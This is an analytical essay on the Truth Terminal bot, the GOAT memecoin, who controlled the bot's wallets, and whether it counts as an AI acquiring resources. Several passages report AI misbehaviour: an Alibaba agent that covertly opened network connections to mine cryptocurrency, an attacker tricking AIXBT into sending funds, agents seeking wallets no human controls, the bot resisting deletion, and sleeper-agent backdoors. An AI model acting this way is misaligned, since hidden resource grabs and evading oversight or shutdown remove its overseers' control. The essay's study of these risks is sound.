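The $600,000 came from traders who bought the token, not from the bot. An X password doesn't let anyone sign a blockchain transfer, so the hijacker could impersonate Ayrey but couldn't spend the coins Ayrey managed. Moving the coins was still sensible, because someone who had broken into his X account might also have reached his email, phone or computer, where he could have stored a key. The key to an ordinary wallet can't be changed like a password, so if it is stolen, the owner has to send the coins to a new address with a new key before the thief takes them.

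On the public ledger, a rescue of this kind looks the same as a theft, because both send the coins to an unfamiliar address. The bot's followers therefore had to take the word of the people involved that this was a rescue. The move was compatible with Ayrey's promise not to adjust the holdings, since the project kept the same tokens at a different address. There is no sign that anyone asked the model first, which is unsurprising in an emergency.

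### The foundation

Ayrey presented the January 2025 foundation as a temporary way to look after Truth Terminal, and compared it to guardianship. According to Coinlive's translation of his announcement, the foundation was to hold all the wallets and intellectual property related to the model. It would also protect the model from interference and help it achieve its goals for as long as it needed people to do so. Ayrey eventually wanted Truth Terminal to become a sovereign, independent entity, subject only to its own expectations.

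The comparison with guardianship is imperfect because a guardian manages a child's money but can't rewrite the child's personality. The foundation's intellectual property presumably included the model's weights, so the people who managed the money could also retrain the model. By that March, Ayrey's lab was preparing to train Truth Terminal towards more "pro-social" values. There were good reasons for this, given some of what the model wrote. But it is unclear what it would mean for the model to be subject only to its own expectations if its guardians could first choose those expectations.

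The announcement, as Coinlive reproduces it, doesn't give the foundation's country, legal form or leaders, or a date or test for ending the guardianship. These details matter because a registered charity usually answers to a regulator, while some private foundations answer to little more than their own boards. The foundation's status in 2026 is also unclear.

The one clue about the wallets is Orb's label for the project's Solana address, "TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig". A multisig (multi-signature) wallet pays out only when a set number of keys sign, such as two out of three. "Truth Collective" may be the foundation's name. If the label is accurate, Ayrey may no longer be able to spend the money alone, but one person can hold several keys, and the label doesn't identify the signers.

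### Why the bot could not own the tokens

Truth Terminal couldn't have owned the tokens even if it had controlled the key, because only a legal person can own property. The law treats human beings as persons, along with organisations such as companies, which can hold assets and go to court in their own names, but it doesn't treat language models as persons. As Lazar explains, the law regards an AI agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. Labelling a wallet "Truth Terminal" therefore doesn't make Truth Terminal the legal owner of the tokens in it.

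The obstacle is that language models have no arrangement comparable to the one for companies. Legislators have created rules for forming companies, and human directors act for them and can be held to account. A model's possible lack of a mind isn't the obstacle, since a company has no mind either.

Ayrey's first idea was a trust, but the trustee would have owned the assets, not Truth Terminal. A trust's beneficiary can sue to make the trustee use the assets properly. Truth Terminal can't sue, so nobody could have enforced an ordinary trust for its benefit, and courts have generally refused to uphold such trusts outside exceptions like charity. A foundation avoids this problem because it can be a legal person itself and exist for a purpose. Truth Terminal can be that purpose without having any rights of its own, much as an art collection can be the purpose of a museum foundation.

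Lazar reports that Ayrey planned to give the model legal authority over its wallet, but doubts that this would satisfy the American tax authorities. The closest available arrangement is probably a foundation whose rules require its directors to follow the model's instructions. The directors would still have to carry out those instructions, and they would be responsible if one was illegal.

The law could change, and Lazar asks whether an agent that supported itself for years, and could gain and lose its own money, should count as a separate entity that people could sue, for example for defamation. One argument in favour is that people it harmed could then claim against its funds. One risk is that developers would avoid liability by giving an agent a small wallet and telling its victims to sue the agent. Truth Terminal would have been a poor first case, because Ayrey was still selecting its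 words and managing its money.

FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Armstrong argued that AI agents would use crypto because they can't pass the identity checks that banks must carry out and blockchains don't require. Anyone can create a crypto wallet by generating a key, so a program can control money that it can't legally own.

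### What real control by the model would need

For Truth Terminal to control its wallet, Ayrey would have needed a key that he couldn't read, software that signed payments when the model decided to make them, and proof that he hadn't altered the model's output. By 2026 engineers had built versions of all three, though mostly for other purposes.

Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch of TEE_HEE, a bot that ran in an enclave (a sealed part of a processor), to the same day as the hijacking of Ayrey's account. Its program took over an X account and generated the private key to an Ethereum wallet inside the enclave. Nous Research explains that the key never left the enclave, so not even the bot's makers knew it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes another method, in which several machines each hold a share of the key and jointly produce a signature without ever assembling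 the whole key. No single operator can then spend the money, although enough of them acting together can.

Even if an agent's software generates its own key on an ordinary computer, anyone with full control of that computer could read the key from its memory. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, an unaudited design for the TON blockchain, lets an agent generate its key this way while recording a human as the wallet's owner.

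Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. They let AI agents send money, trade tokens and pay for online services through x402, a standard for payments between programs. A bot like Truth Terminal could use one to buy pictures from an image generator that accepted x402, without asking Ayrey to pay.

People keep a good deal of control over these wallets. In Coinbase's developer documentation, *Agentic Wallet*, the user funds the wallet and limits what the agent can spend. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* adds that the user signs in with a one-time emailed code. The private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure and never enters the model's prompt, according to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*. This solves the problem Armstrong ran into in 2024, because there is no longer any private information to send to the model.

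Coinbase's descriptions of who controls the wallet don't quite match. Its launch post, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, advertises "true self-custody", while its developer documentation calls the wallet "Coinbase-managed". Circle's guide to a competing product, *agent wallets*, states more clearly that users keep custody and agents operate within spending limits. In both products, the agent is like an employee with a company card.

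The limits are deliberate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an ordinary private key is a poor fit for AI agents because whoever holds it has unlimited control. It recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients, emergency cancellation and human approval for some payments. A business whose agent may fall for a prompt injection has good reason to want these safeguards, but they conflict with Ayrey's hope for a sovereign bot that nobody could overrule.

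The remaining requirement is proof that the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's software, hasn't changed its output. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) mentions Truth Terminal as an example of a public agent whose host could override it, impersonate it or publish only some of its output. In the system the paper describes, the host publishes a document that lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to check each of them. An independent computer, called a notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the company that runs the model. The notary can't read the conversation, but it signs a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Other people can use the signed fingerprint to check that an output came from the listed model.

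The checks are fast enough for a wallet. In the team's tests, an ordinary request to the model Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, it took 2.5 seconds for the first message of a conversation and 6.6 seconds for the 32nd, because the text to be certified kept growing. A trading agent the team built took 5.8 seconds to make each certified decision.

Notaries are useful mainly for models that another company runs. Truth Terminal was Ayrey's own version of Llama, and Grigor and colleagues recommend running that kind of model entirely inside an enclave, which they estimate would slow it by at most 30%. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a way to connect the enclave to the money. A program on the blockchain would hold the funds and could reject any payment that arrived without a certificate from the approved enclave, so the wallet would stop paying if the operator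 replaced the model with a more obedient one.

The operator can still choose among genuine outputs. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can delay outputs, suppress them or reveal them selectively. An operator could rerun the model until it approved a payment that it would usually refuse, just as he could search its branches for a post promoting a coin. The certificate for that approval would still be valid.

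An enclave doesn't solve this by itself either. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which the machine's owner interrupts a program and restores it to an earlier saved state, erasing everything it has done since. One defence is to keep a shared record of the program's latest state on several machines or a blockchain, so that an old copy is easy to recognise. Allen and colleagues warn that systems often implement the blockchain version incorrectly.

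The designers would also have to define what counts as the model's decision. They could count a single continuation, the majority of a hundred, or only a plan that the model kept proposing for a month. The choice would have mattered a great deal for Truth Terminal, whose plans for Andreessen's grant varied. Acting on every continuation might have funded silly songs one day and a server farm the next, and requiring a consistent plan might have prevented any spending at all.

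Even with all this in place, someone has to keep the machine running, and TEE_HEE's makers pointed out that they could unplug it. If the only copy of a key is inside an enclave, nobody can reach the money after a permanent shutdown or hardware failure. A backup prevents this, but whoever can use the backup can also take the money. TEE_HEE's makers accepted that trade-off for its X and email accounts by limiting its exclusive control of them to a week.

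## Was this an AI acquiring resources?

People did almost everything needed to turn Truth Terminal's posts into money and to spend that money. The model contributed mainly by making people want to help it. Writers who agree on most of the facts have drawn very different conclusions, mostly because they disagree about how much that contribution matters.

### Four ways to read the story

People worried about AI risk were quick to call the episode a warning shot, a small accident that reveals a larger danger. On this reading, a model fixated on spreading the goatse religion wrote posts that served its fixation, and a billionaire and then thousands of traders responded with money. Nobody had built the model to move a market, but it did so as a side effect, which is roughly how trouble begins according to the theory of resource acquisition. A more capable system with the same public following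 might move share prices, and a fund connected to it could trade on the movements the system caused. The argument has some force because it doesn't require the model to be clever, only to produce text that traders react to.

Sceptics answer that this is a story about crypto culture. They say that traders in 2024 would put money into almost anything that made them laugh, that the valuations were largely fictitious, and that the bot neither made the coin nor traded it. Protos thinks the false version of the story spread because it confirmed enthusiasts' hopes and pessimists' fears about AI. It credits Ayrey, who could change the model's code or shut it down at any time, and who managed the character so well that traders fooled themselves.

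Lazar accepts most of the sceptics' facts but still thinks the case is important. He expected economic AI agents to be cold calculators and now thinks they are as likely to be strange, crude and very different from one another. He worries most about how they interact. For instance, nobody could have predicted GOAT's rise by studying Truth Terminal, Fi or the promotional bots separately. He compares releasing such agents into the economy to a huge, uncoordinated search for security holes, run by people who stand to profit from what they find. But he opposes a ban, partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because small shocks like this one may help institutions prepare for bigger ones.

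Shanahan and Singler call the case a vivid illustration of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true. The account posted that it would keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed, and a reader created the coin within about an hour. The term describes the order of events well and leaves open whether the model meant what it wrote. But the model also wrote about a server farm in a forest and a campaign to make Ayrey prime minister, and nobody made either happen. The coin was probably different because anyone could create it for less than $2 and hope to profit from it.

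### From a wish to a purchase

An agent that acquires resources for its own ends must complete several separate steps. It must want something, seek the resources to get it, receive them, keep control of them, turn them into a usable form and spend them on what it wanted. It must also prevent people from taking the resources away or switching it off.

| Step | What the model did | What people did | Evidence that the model achieved it |
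|---|---|---|---|
| Having a stable goal | Kept returning to goatse | Ayrey trained it on the subject and selected posts | Good for a fixation, weak for a goal |
| Asking for money | Wrote a priced list and a pitch for a token | Andreessen proposed the grant and asked for the list | Strong for the words, weak for the initiative |
| Getting money | Wrote posts that people enjoyed | Andreessen and owners of tokens sent funds | Strong that the posts helped |
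| Holding it | Nothing | Ayrey, and later the foundation, kept the keys | None |
| Converting it | Nothing on record | Ayrey and a finance committee sold Fartcoin | None |
| Spending it on the goal | Reportedly bargained for an image generator | Ayrey built the connection and took the payment | Weak, from one second-hand story |
| Resisting removal | Wrote that it did not want Ayrey to delete it | Ayrey kept it running and created a foundation to protect it | Strong for the words, none for any action |

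The model did most at the beginning, when the work was writing, and little or nothing once somebody had to operate a wallet. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, attributes the private sale to Ayrey, not the model. An agent with plans for its money should have a view on selling most of it, but nobody seems to have published any view the model had on the sale.

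The image generator is the best evidence that Truth Terminal was acquiring resources. If Andreessen's account is right, the model wanted to make pictures, agreed to pay $1,000 for the ability, got it and used it to post more memes. More memes could bring in more followers and more money, so this would be a complete, if tiny, cycle of resource acquisition. But Ayrey both held the money and supplied the image generator, and he could have connected it for free.

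Ayrey told CIP that when he first ran the model, it wrote that it felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it. He could still have deleted it, and nobody has reported that it tried to copy itself to another computer. By the end of 2024, however, he had a lot to lose by deleting it, because he owned GOAT, whose price depended partly on the bot, and the account had a large following. Companies avoid cancelling their best-selling products for similar reasons. A popular AI system could become hard to switch off even if it had no wish to survive.

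### A goal or a character?

The first step affects all the others, because money that arrives by accident is not a resource an agent has sought. Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* (2025) calls Truth Terminal "egregiously misaligned", meaning its aims departed badly from what people would want. The article also says that Ayrey's training gave the model its interests, fixations and values, many of them from early-2000s internet culture.

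Companies create their polite assistants in a similar way. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI made an early one. OpenAI first trained a model on chats written by people to teach it how an assistant talks. Then 40 contractors ranked the model's answers, and further training favoured the kind they preferred. Ayrey's fine-tuning resembled the first stage, but he used chats in which he had provoked a chatbot. Training produced Truth Terminal's devotion to goatse, just as it produces a commercial chatbot's eagerness to help.

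A trained character may still have goals. A model that played a greedy character all day and had a working bank account could do the same harm whether or not the greed was authentic. It is more useful to ask whether the behaviour is coherent. An agent with a goal should try another method when one fails, give up other things to get what it wants, and still want it next week. Truth Terminal kept to its subject, but its plans for the grant changed from one conversation to the next, and nothing suggests that it ever gave up an easy joke to advance one of them. It was consistent in what it liked to talk about, but that is much weaker evidence of agency than consistently pursuing a goal.

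Truth Terminal's wish for money was also less unusual than it seemed in 2024. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analyses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 18% of the material, more than 19,000 items, concerned tokens, trading and profit, and agents discussed needing to build up capital in wallets that no human controlled. One wrote that it wanted to be "the first agent to pay my own server bills". Either capable models tend to recognise that money is useful, or they were trained on many stories in which an AI wants its freedom. The posts alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would lead agents to write the same things.

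*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing. The researchers discovered that it had opened hidden network connections and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do. This is a much better example of an AI acquiring resources than anything Truth Terminal did, because the agent took a practical step towards getting money without an audience, a donor or a human to carry out its request.

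### Was it a sleeper agent?

Some accounts go further and call Truth Terminal a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it. The term became common in AI safety after researchers at Anthropic built such models in January 2024. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

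The case for applying the term to Truth Terminal rests on the timing of its posts. For its first 18 days on X, the account apparently never mentioned goatse. On 5 July 2024 it announced that it was switching its reading to 4chan, and it began using crude vocabulary the same day. On 8 July, about three hours after a user asked it a question containing the words "deep shitposts", it first mentioned goatse. The subject then became its declared mission. Andreessen offered the $50,000 within two days of that first mention, so he was paying for a mission the account had just made public.

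A simpler explanation fits this striking sequence. Goatse was in the fine-tuning data, so the model always had some chance of bringing it up. Suppose the account published five posts a day, or 90 in those 18 days. If 1% of its posts would normally have been about goatse, the chance of none in 90 is 0.99^90, or about 40%. At 5%, the chance falls to about 1%. Going 18 days without a mention is therefore unremarkable if the subject was rare at first. One crude question was enough to make the subject more likely to come up, and because the model reread its own posts, each mention then made another more likely.

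Ayrey's choice of which posts to publish could have produced the same pattern. He was approving posts that summer, so he may have rejected goatse jokes in June and then let them through in July, when people seemed to enjoy them.

A planted trigger should also work promptly and repeatedly, but nearly three days passed between the supposed trigger, 4chan, and the first mention of goatse. Anyone with the model's weights could easily have tested the hypothesis by running the model many times on the same text, with and without the 4chan material, and counting how often goatse came up. A sudden jump with that material, but not with other crude text, would support the claim. No one has published such a test, and on the present evidence "sleeper agent" is too dramatic a term for a model that picked up a subject from its surroundings and stuck to it.

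### The persuaded operator

Ayrey told CIP that the model was "certainly agentic" and had got him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". His account is the biggest difficulty for sceptics. If it is true, it matters less that he had the private keys. Presidents and chief executives rarely make payments themselves, but they control money because other people do as they ask. An AI with enough willing helpers could have the same kind of power.

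This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a human's signature on every transfer settles the question. A better test is whether Ayrey followed the model's requests even when he would have preferred something else. He gave it a public account and the ability to make pictures, and he kept it running, but these choices also suited an artist and researcher whose experiment was becoming famous. When the model's requests conflicted with his own judgement, he seems to have followed his judgement. He withheld some posts, filtered out much of the crypto talk and prepared to train the model towards different values. There is no report that he released it as open source, which it had requested in July 2024.

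Ayrey has also said, in a podcast interview, that he decided early on to play a gullible researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding. Because he had decided to be persuaded, his compliance is little evidence of how persuasive the model is. The game still had real consequences, since any account he opened for the model while pretending to obey it was a real account.

He had a modest view of the model's abilities, telling CIP that it talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler". He also warned that people who think they are meeting a soul in these systems are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". This is consistent with his claim about persuasion, since toddlers also get adults to do many things without having a strategy.

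The evidence about language models in general is firmer. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The model could talk people into believing the theories. GPT-4o came out a month before Truth Terminal began posting, so models of that generation could persuade people when someone told them to. But changing a stranger's opinion in a conversation is much easier than getting a person to run errands for months, and the experiments did not test whether anyone would send money.

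An agent with money may not need to charm people into helping it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Paid helpers would be easier to find than people like Ayrey, and each might know nothing about the job's purpose.

Willing help is therefore a real resource, and sceptics are wrong to dismiss it just because the helper is human. But it is less secure than a private key, which works for whoever has it, because Ayrey could change his mind. He did change much of what the model read and was allowed to post.

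### One winner among millions of coins

People who find the case alarming also have to account for the fact that they are looking at one of the few coins that succeeded. By late 2024 people were launching an estimated 50,000 coins a day on pump.fun. If one coin in a million reached a value of $1 billion by luck, 100 days at that rate would produce about five of them. Each would have a story attached, and the one about an AI with a religion would get the most attention.

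A memecoin can double in price without help from an AI. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examines 707 memecoins with returns above 100%, using price data from October 2024 to January 2025, the same months as GOAT's rise. In 385 of them, or 54%, a small number of wallets held most of the supply, which makes it easier for their owners to move the price. Concentrated ownership explains GOAT's rise less well than most, because GOAT's supply was unusually spread out.

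Comparing only coins with an AI attached is more relevant but harder. Fi's coin failed, but nobody has counted how many other coins named after chatbots also failed that autumn. Without that count, we can't estimate from GOAT's success how likely an AI account is to make a coin succeed.

People and animals have attracted similar fortunes without trying to acquire resources. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave about a billion dollars' worth of a dog-themed coin, Shiba Inu, to a Covid relief fund in India. The coin's creators had sent him half the supply without his asking, much as somebody later sent Truth Terminal half of all SCOOP. In the autumn of 2024, a coin named after Moo Deng, a baby pygmy hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

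The hippopotamus is a slightly unfair comparison because it couldn't answer its fans. Truth Terminal could reply to a trader, endorse a coin and post an address for gifts. It was closer to a comedian with a popular account, and a comedian who made the same jokes might well have received the same gifts. Unlike a comedian, though, a model can be copied. An operator can run a thousand copies, keep the one that catches on and switch off the rest. Such selection makes GOAT weaker evidence of what one bot can do, and it would also be a cheap strategy for anyone who wanted to repeat the result.

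Selection also doesn't explain everything that happened once the account was famous. The RUSSELL coin jumped when the bot mentioned a dog, and GOAT dropped when traders suspected that a human was writing the posts. These events are evidence that the posts and the belief in an AI author affected prices, but they don't show that a model can reliably make a coin valuable.

### How research papers describe the case

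Some researchers have made the bot sound more independent than it was. Marino and Juels write that somebody gave the agent a wallet containing GOAT and that the agent raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. But strangers sent the GOAT to a wallet that Ayrey managed, and the traders who bought the coin had been promoting it too. Marino and Juels also describe Truth Terminal as the most famous of the AI agents that make their own crypto transactions, though it never made any itself.

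The paper's main argument still holds despite the mistake. The concern is that nobody can freeze an ordinary crypto account or reverse a payment, and that its owner can stay anonymous behind a string of characters. Police can go to a human fraudster's bank, but an agent with its own key may not have one. The paper has better examples of the danger than Truth Terminal, involving agents that could send funds themselves. An attacker tricked AIXBT, a popular crypto bot, into sending away about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

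Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that managed both a social media account and a crypto wallet. Their own definitions show what is wrong with this. They set out four levels on the way to a "self-sovereign" agent, one that can pay for its own existence and survive without its maker. At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power. An agent reaches the second when it controls its own funds and its expected income at least covers its costs:

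E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of running the agent over that period, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Truth Terminal met the financial half of this test, because even a small part of the Fartcoin sale would have paid for years of computing. It failed the other half because it controlled none of the money. By these definitions it was a first-level agent with a rich sponsor, and most of the sponsor's new wealth came from the agent's fans.

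Truth Terminal did not meet the third level, which requires an agent to set up new copies of itself faster than people can shut them down, or the fourth, which requires it to revise its own methods as conditions change. Ayrey had been trying to automate his side of a conversation, although Qu and colleagues also cite Truth Terminal as an agent that its developer built to generate revenue.

*Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, October 2024) uses the case to promote a rival bot called Zerebro. It cites GOAT as proof that stories written by an AI can have economic effects, then describes how Zerebro's developers gave the bot a wallet with a little money and software that could operate a computer screen. According to the paper, the bot filled in the forms on pump.fun, launched its own coin and promoted it until the coin was worth $13 million. If so, Zerebro did what many people wrongly believed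 Truth Terminal had done. The paper attributes the rise to viral memes and "collective belief", but it doesn't compare the coin with similar ones that had no AI behind them. Yu also had an interest in the bot's success.

### Do later agents earn their own money?

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026; a different Yu) offers the most detailed evidence on the agents that followed Truth Terminal. The researchers began with about 1,900 crypto projects that advertised a connection to AI, identified 1,035 that offered trading or investment services, and examined ten of these closely. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Even where a project's wallet was public, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started a trade, because the ledger doesn't record who made the decision. The developers of the ElizaOS toolkit told them that "LLMs cannot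 trade well" without human insight.

The team then measured the profits of 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from any of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, including Truth Terminal. They treated each daily increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's typical price and each decrease as a sale, and valued whatever was left at the latest price.

By February 2026 the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million on paper, while the people who bought their tokens were down $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. Solana's currency fell 54% from peak to trough during the study, so the decline in the wider crypto market can't explain all of the loss. Among the wallets that made money, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. The paper gives two figures for the holders' combined profit at its peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, but the final loss doesn't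 depend on which is right. Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, so they had no obvious reason to make the business look bad.

As a group, GOAT's buyers were $24.1 million ahead, and 35.8% of the 287,946 wallets had made a profit, the highest share of any project in the study. But 53.8% had lost money, and the median result was a loss of one cent.

The study also reports a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, but the loss is probably an artifact of the method. Daily balances don't show whether coins were bought or received as gifts, and most of the wallet's holdings were gifts. If the wallet was given SCOOP worth $7 million and the coin later became worthless, the calculation would show a $7 million loss, even though nobody had paid for the coins.

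The paper's figure for Truth Terminal's remaining holdings, $17,485 at the end of November 2025, is also doubtful. The 5.1 million Fartcoin left after the private sale would have been worth that little only if the price had fallen to about a third of a cent, but the coin still traded at 12 cents a year later. The tokens may have moved, or the team may have looked at a different wallet. The paper says that Truth Terminal provides no address for checking its trades, but elsewhere it includes the project among those with a public treasury. It also calls Andreessen's grant an investment.

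The broader results are more reliable than those for Truth Terminal, and they give little support to the idea that these agents were earning a living. Most of the money came from people who bought a token because it was linked to an AI, which is also where Truth Terminal's fortune came from. This kind of income depends on novelty and tends to run out.

Ordinary work is a better test of whether an agent can support itself. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects, such as animation and architectural design, in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% to a professional standard. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some systems, they report, cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. Earnings of $200 a week would barely cover that, if the income lasted and there were no other expenses. The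 benchmark and blogging results both date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

By 2026, agents were also doing business with one another. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a marketplace that reported 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions worth a total of $50 million, or about 30 cents per transaction and $725 per bot. These figures measure turnover rather than profit, and they don't show who owned the bots or kept the proceeds. Still, Lazar's forecast of an economy that includes AI agents has proved more accurate than the description of Truth Terminal as a self-made millionaire.

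Truth Terminal is a poor guide to what AI agents can do, because it was a modified 2024 model whose main tool was a command for posting jokes. Qu and colleagues note that by early 2026 Anthropic had shown that a team of agents could, with little human guidance, write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Truth Terminal never held, converted or invested its money, but a system capable of such work might do all three if it had its own wallet.
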